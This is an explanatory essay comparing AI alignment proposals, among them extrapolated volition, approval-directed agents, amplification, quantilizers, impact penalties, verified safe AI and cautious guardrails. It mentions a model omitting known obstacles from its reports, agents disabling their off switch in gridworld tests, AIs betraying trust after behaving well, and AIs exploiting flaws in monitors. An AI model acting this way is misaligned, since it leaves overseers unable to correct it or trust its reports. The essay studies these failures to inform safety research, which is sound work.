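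Progress has been more uneven where quality is a matter of judgement. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, it published results in which the model did far better in subjects with clear right and wrong answers, such as calculus and chemistry, than in free-response writing.

This fits Dai's expectation that skill at checkable tasks will improve faster than judgement. But free-response writing is not philosophy, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since o1, so the comparison doesn't show how large the gap is in philosophy today or how long it will last.

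Most assessments of how well models do philosophy are informal. Bentham's Bulldog places current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening* features the AI safety researcher known as davidad, who was surprised in 2025 when successive leading models began to answer his "wisdom probes" well. These are two people's impressions, and a model trained on enough philosophy might give the same impression by skillfully repeating it.

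Whether this case succeeds also depends on what philosophy is for. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that philosophers should clarify language instead of building theories, and language models already do a lot of clarifying. But Dai needs an AI that can discover that an accepted framework is wrong. In 1963, for example, Edmund Gettier published short counterexamples to the idea that knowledge is justified true belief, and most philosophers accepted them. A developer could train a model only on earlier writing and test whether it finds the counterexamples, or at least recognises their force. However, there is much less early text to train on, and a success would concern a question on which philosophers now largely agree.

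Bentham's Bulldog discusses two ways to go further. In one, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of these AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if the graders at every step can recognise philosophy somewhat better than their own. In a Forethought conversation, Fin Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough. The speakers also considered the risk that people would reject moral conclusions that seem weird, and so settle permanently on something mediocre.

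The other plan comes from Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI. Developers would build several AIs with different rules for forming beliefs. Some rules might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to simple general principles. The developers would test which rules work best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the AIs that use those rules philosophical questions.

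A contest of this kind would expose a lot of bad reasoning, including the bad reasoning behind some bad philosophy. But two AIs could agree on every theorem and forecast and still disagree about whether simulated minds matter morally. In the flood case, both would predict the same screams, but only the one that thinks simulated minds matter would cancel the simulations. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good methods may not be enough if the right moral view depends on starting from the right intuitions.

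## The case for relying on human judgement instead

If good moral reasoning depends on starting from the right intuitions, it may be easier to rely on people's intuitions than to write down a theory. An instruction can point to good judgement without defining it. A customer who can't say what makes a wine good can still ask a shop for whichever one her most knowledgeable friend would pick after tasting everything on the shelves. The instruction is short and has a definite answer, even though neither she nor the shop knows it yet. Developers could similarly tell an AI to act on whatever certain people would conclude after long and careful thought, and leave the AI to work out what that is.

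### What people would want if they knew more

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which relies on a difference between what people decide and what they want. The LessWrong Wiki's page of the same name illustrates this with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but you know that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A respects his decision but doesn't help him. To help, you work out which box he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was, and give him that one.

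An AI would do the same for everybody. The procedure that LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes goes roughly like this:

1. Predict what a person would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more like the person she wishes she were, and had grown up further together with other people.
2. Repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole.
3. Keep the wishes on which these idealised people converge.
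4. Derive the AI's goals from those wishes.

In the flood case, the AI would have to predict what people would think about simulated minds if they understood brains completely and had argued about the question for centuries. If nearly all of them would oppose the simulated floods, the AI would cancel the floods, even though nobody today can show that canceling them is right. If people would still disagree, the procedure gives the AI no answer.

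Most of the difficulty is in the first step. Fred lacks only one fact, so there is little doubt about what a better-informed Fred would want. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay Dai published in 2026, one reader points out that the results of larger improvements depend on the order in which they are made. Everything people learn affects how they take in what they learn next, so someone who reads world history before philosophy may end up with different values from someone who does the reverse. Slightly different versions of the same procedure could then produce very different results.

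The reader compares reflection to factorising a very large number. After a hundred years of using her best method, a person may have found only the factors 2 and 7. A hint could show her a factor she had missed, but a hypnotist could also convince her that the answer is 2 × 2, so she needs a way to tell helpful hints from harmful ones. Another reader objects that a number has only one factorisation, whatever method people use, while on some views of ethics a person's values are whatever her reflection produces. But if that is right, developers who choose the procedure for reflection are partly choosing everybody's values.

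Timing is also a problem. Christiano proposed a related design in 2012, in which an AI would act on the conclusions of a person thinking in a safe simulated environment. Dai objected in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* that such designs seem to need superhuman power before they can solve their philosophical problems. Nobody could test them safely, and it is unclear what would keep them harmless until they had solved those problems. Yudkowsky himself later became more optimistic about giving the first very powerful AI limited tasks instead.

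### What an overseer would approve of

Christiano's approval-directed agents need to predict much less. The agent predicts how highly its overseer would rate each possible next action if she thought about it at length, then takes the one with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't need a goal for the whole future or a theory of what everyone on Earth would want.

Suppose the AI in the release case has an overseer, Ruth. The AI could recommend release, run a sixth experiment, or tell her that the first five depend on one assumption. It predicts that after a week's thought Ruth would rate these actions 2, 6 and 9 out of 10, so it tells her about the assumption. In practice, she might have read the report for an hour and approved the release. The design works only if the AI predicts her considered rating rather than her quick one, but quick ratings take much less time to collect for training.

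Approval is also only one thing an AI could learn from people. A reader of Dai's essay distinguishes approving of something from wanting it and from enjoying it. Someone with a compulsion may want to close a door exactly ten times without enjoying it, and many people approve of exercise they don't enjoy. Approval probably comes closest to considered judgement, but a developer who picks it is taking a position on which part of human psychology should count.

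Christiano thinks the AI needs only a rough picture of its overseer. In a passage that Dewey quotes, he points out that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. He compares good behaviour to the floor of a huge crater. An AI that lands anywhere inside the crater will ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, and their corrections will bring it to the floor. This is plausible for killing, because almost nobody misjudges whether people would approve of it. It is less reassuring about manipulation, Carlsmith's main exception, because an AI with a slightly wrong idea of manipulation could influence the people who are supposed to correct it.

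### Dividing a question among assistants

Ruth can't usefully approve of a plan she doesn't understand, however long she thinks about it. To address this, Christiano proposes amplification, in which a person works with AI assistants on questions too hard for her alone, and developers then train a model to imitate the whole group.

Developers start with a model, M0, that answers simple questions about as well as Ruth could in an hour. Ruth takes a harder question, splits it into parts, gives the parts to copies of M0, and combines their answers. After many such sessions, the developers train a new model, M1, to produce the combined answers directly. Ruth then works with copies of M1 on still harder questions, and the developers train M2 to produce the answers from those sessions.

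Suppose the question is how likely all five experiments in the release case are to miss the flaw if it is there.

At the first level, Ruth practises on single experiments. She asks one copy of M0 what an experiment measures, another how the flaw would have to behave to affect that measurement, and a third how often it would behave differently. She concludes that the experiment misses the flaw if the model behaves well whenever it notices a test, and she puts the chance of that at one in ten. From many sessions like this, M1 learns to report how likely any single experiment is to miss the flaw, and why.

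**Second level.** Ruth now takes the whole question. She gives each of the five experiments to a copy of M1, and each copy reports a one in ten chance that its experiment misses the flaw, along with a reason. She gives the five reasons to a sixth copy and asks whether they could all apply at once. It answers that all five are the same reason, so Ruth puts the chance that all five experiments miss the flaw at one in ten. M2 then learns to do in one step what Ruth and the six copies did together.

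If Ruth had asked the copies only for numbers, she might have multiplied them, and M2 would have learned the original report's mistake even though every copy had answered correctly. To avoid that mistake, she had to know that multiplying probabilities is valid only when the events are independent. That rule is part of a theory of correct reasoning, and in amplification it can come only from Ruth.

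The method could scale a long way. If Ruth always used five assistants and each person's share of the work took an hour, M1 would represent 6 hours of work and M2 would represent 31. After ten levels, the model would represent more than 12 million hours, though nobody would have actually worked them. But a habit of Ruth's that does no harm in an hour's work would be present in all of those hours.

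Oversight can similarly take little human time. If a model makes each decision in a second and Ruth checks only one in 100,000, she can spend an eight-hour day on each check and still average about 0.3 seconds per decision the model makes. This sample gives a good idea of the model's average quality, but a single catastrophic decision has only a one in 100,000 chance of being checked. Christiano therefore also wanted developers to train models on cases designed to make them fail, and to let a group of models act only when all of them agree. Requiring agreement helps little if the models all make the same mistake.

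In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve AI safety on paper in advance. He argued that most cleanly stated technical problems turn out to be either impossible or not very hard. According to the interview, MIRI thought his proposals only hid the central difficulty, but he wasn't yet convinced that there was one. He said he would be less optimistic if, despite modest efforts to prevent it, an AI behaved well only to win people's trust and betray them later. GPT-6.2 Astra's habit of leaving known obstacles out of its reports is much milder, but it makes it harder for an overseer to know what she is approving.

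### Whether acceptable steps lead to acceptable conclusions

Dewey thought this general approach, which he calls learning to reason from humans, looked more promising than agent design. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, he argues that if they could become confident that the system reasons this way, they could also be confident in its decisions, because it could reach a very harmful one only through a series of steps that people endorse. Those steps would include the rules of thumb and sanity checks people use when they aren't sure which theory of evidence or decision is correct. The system could also consult people more often in unfamiliar situations or when an action might do great harm.

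He thought MIRI's agent-design research, once mature, had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other safety research. He lowered this estimate to about 10% when he took the alternatives into account.

However, reviewers can accept every step of an argument and still reach a conclusion they should reject. Suppose Ruth endorses a step if it is at least 95% likely to be right, given that the earlier steps are. If an argument has 14 steps that only just pass, the probability that they are all right is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, so the argument more likely than not contains a mistake. The preface paradox describes a similar case, in which an author has good reason to believe each sentence in her book and also to believe that the book contains an error. Ruth can avoid this problem by keeping track of the total uncertainty, but then she is judging the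 argument as a whole by a rule of probability theory.

An AI could also search through thousands of acceptable chains of reasoning for one that leads to a predetermined conclusion. Dewey anticipated a version of this problem and argued that an AI that reasons as people do won't look for strange extreme cases unless human reasoning endorses looking for them. But training is a search for reasoning that reviewers approve of, whether or not it is sound, and it happens before the AI presents any steps. The argument also requires that the steps Ruth endorses produce the decision. If a subsystem does the planning, the system could show her acceptable steps and decide on other grounds.

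The strongest point in Dewey's favour is that human judgement can cope with problems nobody foresaw. After a few long arguments have misled her, Ruth may begin to distrust long arguments without any theorist telling her to. A formally designed system has only the safeguards its designers thought of. Dewey expected early systems to show some of the important failures, though he accepted that others would appear only in systems capable enough to hide them.

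Christiano worried that learned rules of reasoning might make it much harder to align a system far more powerful than a person, and that some parts of agent design, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, might turn out to be necessary for reliability. In the discussion, a critic objected that an AI could be at a competitive disadvantage if its overseer disapproved of a technique because it might be dangerous, since a rival with a less careful overseer could still use it. The critic also suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's partly because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano replied that his approach was concrete enough for people to criticise actual code.

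### Giving people time to think

Dai used the phrase "metaphilosophical paternalism" for how much outside support and correction people need before they can be expected to work out what they really value. He thought MIRI's researchers expected people to need a lot of support but believed somebody could design it. Christiano seemed to expect people to need much less. His 2012 design gave them a safe simulated environment, but his later proposals left them facing manipulative messages from superintelligent AIs, with little time to respond. Dai was more pessimistic than either. He wrote that without experiments or proofs to check ideas against, people's thinking tends to diverge, as it does in politics and religion.

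Taylor suggested a thought experiment to find out where they disagreed. An AI puts a group of people in a secure place with food and housing. It acquires as much power as it can while keeping them safe, and after 100 years it asks them what to do next. They can decide some questions then and leave the rest for another century. (Only the people inside survive, which Taylor recognised as a flaw, but she wanted to know what else Dai would object to.)

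Christiano thought this AI wouldn't need to be good at philosophy. It would need to understand what it means to keep the place "secure" and to give the people inside "meaningful control" over the resources it collects. Those people could do the philosophy. One person thinking for a day would be fine, he wrote, and ten people thinking for ten days would be better. They would only need to be able to make progress, by which he meant becoming wiser without losing their values.

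Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives some support to the idea that an AI could guard people for so long. It argues that an institution run by advanced AI could faithfully pursue a set of values for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself, which is a demanding condition. Such an institution could also preserve a mistake for just as long, so its founders would have to describe its task correctly at the start.

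Dai objected that making some progress isn't enough. The group might solve the easy philosophical problems, or the easy parts of hard ones, and then get stuck on a problem beyond their ability with nobody else left to help. He also asked how many of them would vote to go back for another 100 years if, after the first 100, they still didn't know how to safely use the enormous power waiting for them. Christiano thought many people would be happy to go back, because the place could gradually grow into a city and then a country, with a better life for everyone in it.

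They also disagreed about security. Christiano thought the settlement would be no harder to protect than the AI's own hardware, and that the AI could refuse to pass on any messages from outside. Dai pointed out that an AI can copy itself, compare the copies, spread across many locations and redesign its own software, while a settlement of people can do none of this. He added that an attacker might influence the people in a way that the AI's definition of "secure" didn't cover, perhaps with technology nobody had imagined when the developers wrote it. Christiano replied that the AI wouldn't need an explicit definition, only a good enough understanding of what people mean, and that the difference between people and AIs would matter only until technology allowed people to run as computer programs too.

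Another participant raised a problem that seems more serious for Christiano. Suppose the group discovers after 100 years that AIs should make decisions by some entirely new principle. The AI guarding them was built by people who didn't know about this principle, so it may be unable to understand an instruction to follow it. Christiano answered that an AI that does what people want could still step aside for a better design. But the AI would then have to recognise the request as legitimate, even if it couldn't understand the reasons.

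Dai's last major objection was that the guardian might have to negotiate while its people were still thinking, because he expected AIs to gain a lot by merging into coalitions. Christiano suggested a simple method in which two parties with equal influence build one agent to gather resources, and later flip a coin to decide which of them controls it.

Dai replied that the coin flip is bad for a party that dislikes risk. Suppose the winner gets 99 of 100 units of resources and the loser gets 1. If one party's utility is proportional to its resources, the gamble is worth 50 units to it, the same as an equal split. If the other's utility is the logarithm of its resources, the gamble is worth only √(99 × 1), or about 10 units. If the parties flip the coin when talks fail, the second party will have to make large concessions to avoid the flip.

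Christiano thought the alternative might be a gamble anyway, because a party that doesn't mind risk can keep making risky bets until it is ruined or strong enough to win a war. Dai gave a case where it isn't, in which three parties each hold a third of the universe and any attack ends in stalemate unless two of them join forces against the third. Christiano expected simple methods to capture most of the value in any case, and regarded bargaining as a problem that people could work on separately. But a guardian that has to negotiate before its people have finished thinking needs some standard for a good bargain, so it can't leave all of decision theory to them.

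Christiano also argued that Dai's worries should at most halve the value of his own research. Suppose humanity learns to coordinate with probability P₁ before it builds AI that would be catastrophic without his work, and with probability P₂ before the next great hurdle, such as a philosophical problem that people must solve in time. If there are no further hurdles, the work's value is 1 − P₁, the probability that people need it. If there is one, the value is P₂ − P₁, the probability that people need the work and then coordinate before the hurdle. If P₁ is 20% and P₂ is 60%, the value falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

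The conclusion depends on P₂ being that high. Christiano assumed at least an even chance that people who had failed to coordinate before advanced AI would coordinate afterwards, which seemed far too optimistic to Dai. Dai also thought that philosophical hurdles differ from dangerous technologies. Nearly every AI has a reason to help prevent a technology that could destroy everything. But an AI that waits for people to answer a philosophical question gives an advantage to AIs that don't wait, and those AIs have no reason to agree to a delay.

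### Whether people are safe to rely on

Dai and Christiano both assumed that people would eventually do well in good enough conditions. In *Metaphilosophical competence can't be disentangled from alignment* (2018), Zhu asks the reader to imagine a button that makes one chosen person vastly more intelligent and powerful than everyone else. Most people care about humanity's future, yet he would be uneasy about pressing the button for almost anyone. That person might become convinced of something badly wrong and never change her mind, since nobody could make her listen. Or she might do something irreversible before she understood the danger. An AI that shared her values and reasoned as she does would carry the same risks, so Zhu doesn't consider an AI aligned in the sense that matters unless it is also good at finding out when it is wrong.

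Dai goes further in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, arguing that people aren't safe as builders or overseers of powerful AI, or as the standard to which developers align it. In his view, people have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. They care a great deal about status but rarely discuss how this affects their plans for the world. Flattery, charismatic leaders and plausible philosophical arguments can easily lead them astray. Neither more time to think nor an AI that sincerely helps people think will necessarily correct these faults.

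His examples of overconfidence include early MIRI and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. One reader answered that FTX looks more like fraud and bad incentives than a philosophical error. The reader also argued that some of the supposed flaws may be useful, because a society that gave its highest status to reflection might get little done. These are reasonable doubts about the list, but they don't restore confidence in human overseers, because a fraudulent overseer is at least as dangerous as a confused one.

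Dai still has some hope, because people have somehow made moral and philosophical progress over a very long time. He would preserve the conditions for that progress and keep anyone from gaining the power to stop it for good. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a "Long Reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and then takes its time over the biggest decisions, and he told Dai that he saw their ideas as parts of the same thing. Ord thinks the process could take thousands of years, and in the meantime he would use narrower tools, such as theorem provers, instead of building a superintelligence. He would secure humanity's survival before the reflection begins, but Dai doubts that people can be secure until they have corrected most of their flaws, since they might end the process early out of overconfidence.

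If moral progress comes from many people correcting one another, it also matters whose judgement an AI copies. One reader of Dai's essay credits progress to a network of people with different blind spots, and warns that the network would weaken if a few AI models produced most of society's thinking. A tree of millions of imitation Ruths has the same weakness, because they all share her blind spots. Developers could train on many people who disagree, but they would then need a way to combine those people's judgements without simply counting votes.

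Dai's criticism also applies to formal theories, because people would have to write them and decide whether they were correct. A mistake in an axiom might even be harder to notice than a mistake by an overseer, who can change her mind. So the criticism is a stronger argument for delay than for choosing MIRI's research over Christiano's.

### What human judgement leaves undefined

Relying on human judgement removes the need to define a correct conclusion, but developers still have to decide what makes deliberation trustworthy. They need to know which changes to a person count as learning and which as corruption, and how to combine partial answers. Christiano acknowledged some of this for amplification in his reply to critics, writing that both his approach and MIRI's require researchers to break thinking into smaller steps. MIRI's steps have to be simple enough for a computer to carry out,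 such as a single logical deduction or a change to the probability of one hypothesis. His only have to be simple enough for a person, who can decide what to do as questions come up during training, so nobody has to specify every response in advance.

He concluded that a solution to MIRI's problem would also solve his, but not the other way round. His critic wasn't convinced, because a formal theory might require Ruth to search every possible plan for the one with the highest utility, and Ruth has no utility function. If the critic is right, human judgement needs its own theory of how creatures without fixed goals can think well together, and progress on ideal agents might not provide it.

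## The case for restricting plans rather than reasoning

Some researchers would keep an AI's plans within safe limits, whatever reasoning produced them. Similarly, a bank can limit how much money a clerk may transfer without knowing how the clerk makes decisions, and the limit works on careless and dishonest clerks alike. With such limits on AI, nobody would have to formalise good reasoning, and an overseer wouldn't have to follow every step the AI took to reach a plan. But setting the limits takes knowledge of the world, of people, or of what counts as harm.

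### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor proposed a simple limit of this kind in a paper on what she called quantilizers. Its abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reprints, gives the example of an AI that has to win money on the stock market and isn't penalized for causing a crash. The plan that wins the most money may well be one that crashes the market.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans that people already trust, such as those experienced traders would write. It ranks these plans by expected winnings and keeps the top fraction q. Instead of choosing the highest-scoring plan, it picks one of the remaining plans at random, and a plan the traders would write twice as often as another is twice as likely to be picked. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formally defines the cut-off as the lowest utility that a plan from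 the base distribution exceeds with probability at most q, and handles ties at the cut-off in proportion to the base probabilities.

Let P(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution and P′(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Plans below the cut-off drop to zero and those above it become 1/q times as likely, so P′(a) is never more than P(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

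Σ P′(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) × c(a), summed over all plans a

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would have been if the AI had copied the traders. This bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

Suppose one in a million of the traders' actions would cause a catastrophe, and q is 0.01. The chance that the quantilizer picks such an action is at most 100 times that, or one in 10,000. Over 1,000 actions, the total risk is at most 10%. The risk per action reaches one in 10,000 only if all the catastrophic actions rank in the top 1%, and it stays at one in a million if they are spread evenly through the ranking.

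The 10% limit also assumes that the base distribution is equally safe at every step. A quantilizer may reach situations that no trader would have reached, where the traders' usual next move could be much more dangerous. Each choice can make an action up to 100 times as likely, so a sequence of 1,000 actions can become up to 100¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Designers could avoid this by having the AI choose once among complete plans of 1,000 actions each. If the traders' complete plans have a risk of about one in 1,000, the limit is again 10%, without any assumption about single steps. But the AI would then do no better than the traders' best 1% of complete plans.

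It is also hard to establish that the base risk is so low. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a million is catastrophic, people would need to see about three million plans without a catastrophe. Traders may have made that many trades, but developers have not released that many AI models.

In the release case, a quantilizer might not help at all. If competent people combine their evidence wrongly in one release plan out of 50, the upper limit on the quantilizer's chance of choosing such a plan is 200% with q at 0.01, which rules nothing out, and 20% with q at 0.1. Quantilizers protect against mistakes that the trusted source rarely makes, but people often treat related evidence as independent.

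Random choice can also protect against a faulty score. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states, for instance because a sensor is broken. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9, but five of them are corrupt and have a true reward of 0. An agent that spends equal time in all 100 gets an average true reward of at least 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. An agent that goes to the state with the highest displayed reward may end up in a corrupt one and get nothing. The paper's general guarantee can be much weaker when an agent can spend only a small part of its time in high-reward states.

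A quantilizer with q at 0.01 is roughly comparable to someone who asks experts for 100 plans and takes the best. That is useful, but it won't produce a plan that experts would think of only once in a billion attempts. Reaching such plans would require a q of about one in a billion, and the guarantee would then be worthless unless the base risk were far lower than that.

### Limiting how much an action changes

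Another approach penalises an AI for changing its surroundings too much. Alexander Turner and his colleagues developed a version called attainable utility preservation, which gives an agent a set of extra goals and measures how much each action would change its ability to reach them. The method uses these goals to measure how many options an action opens or closes, and the agent doesn't pursue them.

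*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out the method. For each extra goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect from then on if it took action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. Let a₀ be a baseline action, such as doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀), with both sums over all the extra goals

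where R is the reward for its task and λ sets how cautious it is.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a crate in the way. It earns 1.0 for pushing the crate into a corner, where it will stay stuck, and 0.9 for taking the longer way round. If the robot did nothing, it could reach values of 10, 8 and 6 on three extra goals, 24 in total. After pushing the crate it could reach only 10, 2 and 1, which changes the total by 11. If going round changes the total by 0.2, the penalties are λ × 11/24 for pushing and λ × 0.2/24 for going round. The robot goes round only if λ is more than about 0.22.

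*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) tested the method in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of a few squares. In one, the agent's direct route pushes a crate permanently into a corner, and in another, the agent can disable its off switch. An agent without the penalty pushed the crate into the corner and disabled the switch. Adding the penalty prevented both, even though the agent's extra goals were random and had nothing to do with crates or switches.

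The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages an agent from acquiring resources it doesn't need. But it measures only the agent's own abilities. An AI that runs a country's food supply could leave a region hungry without changing what the AI can achieve. In a gridworld, a stuck crate limits the agent in much the same way as everyone else, which probably helps explain why random goals worked so well there.

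Somebody also has to choose λ, because the agent does damage if it is too low and never does anything if it is too high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes adjusting λ during use with conformal methods, statistical techniques that keep the long-run rate of errors near a chosen level. It also replaces the Q-values with any function that scores actions. The method offers a guarantee after a finite number of decisions, which a logical inductor does not. But the guarantee only covers how often bad outcomes occur, so it suits a system that makes many small decisions better than one that makes a single irreversible decision. The method also requires somebody to recognise a bad outcome when it happens.

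### Proving that a plan is acceptable

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear power plants have to show in advance that a design is safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple (the davidad who tried "wisdom probes" on language models), Skalse and colleagues want the same for powerful AI. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before better theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Testing alone gives much less assurance. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

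The proposal has three parts. A safety specification states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model describes what would happen if the AI produced a given output. A verifier then proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI that came up with the plan can remain completely opaque, because the proof is about the plan's effects.

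Both the specification and the world model can be more or less rigorous. The weakest world model in the proposal is a trained simulator that nobody understands. Stronger ones are causal models that human experts have checked, and the most ambitious are provably consistent with the laws of physics. The weakest specifications are the intuitions of human judges. Written rules that an opaque AI interprets are more rigorous, followed by formal rules for a few limited properties, like those engineers already write for robots that must avoid collisions. The most ambitious specification is a complete account of everything people might want in every situation.

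In the release case, the proof would depend on what the world model contained about the five experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two safety components each fail at most one time in n, and fail independently, both will fail at most one time in n². A verifier that relied on a similar assumption of independence between the experiments would prove that all five miss the flaw at most one time in 100,000, and every line of the proof would be valid. Still, the assumption would be written down where a reviewer could question it, whereas the AI's report only implied it.

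One objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe for n steps according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps and an ε of one in 10,000, that is about 90%. But using this bound requires knowing ε, and it is hard to estimate how often a model will fail in situations that nobody has seen.

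Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI must predict the world well to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI becomes dangerous in this way, a good enough world model must be possible. That seems right, but the model may exist only as weights inside the AI, and people need one they can check. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that for something as complicated as human behaviour, there may be a trade-off between how accurate a model is and how well people can understand it.

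They get around this by having the world model list everything people might do and requiring the verifier to show that the plan is safe in every case. This approach resembles Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and is just as sensitive to what the list contains. For example, if a flood model allows every resident to run in any direction, hardly any evacuation plan will pass.

Their last reply is the most persuasive. They write that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that people can write down enough of them to prove anything about a powerful plan.

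Progress since 2024 has mostly been on smaller problems. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can work with. It cites research in which the error from simplifying could be measured, and in which agents used what they had learned about nearby situations to improve their behaviour with a guarantee of safety. These components are useful, but the paper presents their combination as a vision for future work.

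*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews research on how world models fail. Yu argues that accurate prediction doesn't make a system safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, memory, evaluation of plans or execution of them, and can then persist when the model updates. A proof about a plan could therefore be correct but fail to cover the system that executes it.

### Heeding the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

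If nobody can identify the correct world model, a safety check could consult many. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the danger, the members who are wrong may pull the average below the true risk. If it uses the highest estimate, the result will never be lower than the true risk, because one member's estimate is correct.

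Some members' theories fit the evidence much better than others, so the committee shouldn't include them all. The proposal ranks the theories from most to least probable given the data, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. A guardrail then blocks an action if any remaining theory gives it too high a probability of causing harm.

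Suppose that two theories remain after the five clean experiments. Under the first, which has a probability of 99%, the experiments miss the flaw independently, and the chance of a flaw is one in 400,000. Under the second, which has a probability of 1%, the experiments share an assumption, and the chance of a flaw is 2.4%. The weighted average is about 0.024%, so if the company accepts risks up to 1%, a guardrail that uses the average approves the release. The cautious guardrail keeps both theories and blocks the release if α is 0.5%, but it drops the second theory and approves the release if α is 5%.

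Bengio and colleagues prove that the cautious guardrail can be trusted if α is less than δ × p, where p is the true theory's starting probability and δ is the risk of error one is willing to accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory then stays on the list forever and the guardrail never underestimates the danger. This guarantee holds even though an AI's own actions affect what it observes next. Another version requires data from a fixed source and applies only after some unspecified amount of data has come in.

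Their experiment used a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm had up to ten features, and a hidden rule determined which features paid. The machine exploded if a payout exceeded a threshold, which represented cases where profit conflicts with safety. An agent learned the rule by playing for up to 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. Values in between did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with both less reward and more explosions. Even a guardrail that knew the true rule allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk per round, because over 25 rounds that risk gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

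The 1,024 possible rules started with equal probabilities, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about one in 20,000. In the real world, the true theory would start with a far lower probability, especially under Solomonoff's weights. A guardrail with an α low enough to include it would also have to take into account an enormous number of strange theories that fit the data, and some of them would predict disaster from almost any action. If the true theory starts with a probability of zero, the guarantee doesn't apply.

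Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution among six open problems. They also don't know how to calculate the probabilities efficiently, find the most pessimistic theory quickly enough, reason with partial theories, or turn a rule written in ordinary language into a quantity the guardrail can estimate. The sixth problem is that a trained network would have to approximate all of this, and the AI that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

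The guardrail may also learn the wrong idea of harm. One theory might predict harm, while another predicts only that somebody will record harm. Both fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, but once somebody tampers with the records, the data will favour the wrong theory. The researchers again propose keeping both theories. If the correct one counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

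In 2025 Bengio and others proposed a larger design called Scientist AI, which isn't meant to have goals in the world. One part generates theories to explain the data, another uses those theories to answer questions, and both keep track of their uncertainty. People could use it for research or as a guardrail on a separate AI that acts.

However, if developers build both parts from trained networks, Taylor's worry about subsystems still applies. Developers need some reason to think that no subsystem is choosing answers for the effects of those answers, because an answer that changes what people do is also a kind of action.

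### Whether strong plans are dangerous in themselves

Yudkowsky doubts that a plan can be both safe by default and strong enough to matter. He argued this in online conversations that began in September 2021, mainly with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, and later with Shah. His example of a pivotal act was building tiny self-replicating machines that melt all GPUs, the chips that run most AI. The plan would contain megabytes of instructions, and no person could check what they were all for.

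In his view, the danger comes from the search for something that works, whatever does the searching. He asked Ngo to imagine a time machine that outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips. It has no mind and wants nothing, but its output could still kill everyone, because killing the people who might interfere would lead to more paperclips. Soares gave the smaller example of sending a laser beam across a room. A good plan has to avoid fog, and for the same reason it would include stopping people from filling the room with fog.

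It also makes little difference who carries out the plan. If an AI designs a dangerous DNA sequence, the result is the same whether the AI or a person sends it to a laboratory. Yudkowsky accepted that a planner would be somewhat less dangerous if it considered only hypothetical situations, but anybody could give it a description of the real world and carry out its answer.

This objection is most damaging to quantilizers. Suppose only one plan in a billion from the base distribution is strong enough for a pivotal act, and nine out of ten of those strong plans are dangerous. If q is 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a one in ten million chance of picking a strong plan. Lowering q to one in a billion makes it reliably pick a strong plan, provided strong plans rank highest, but nine times out of ten that plan will be dangerous.

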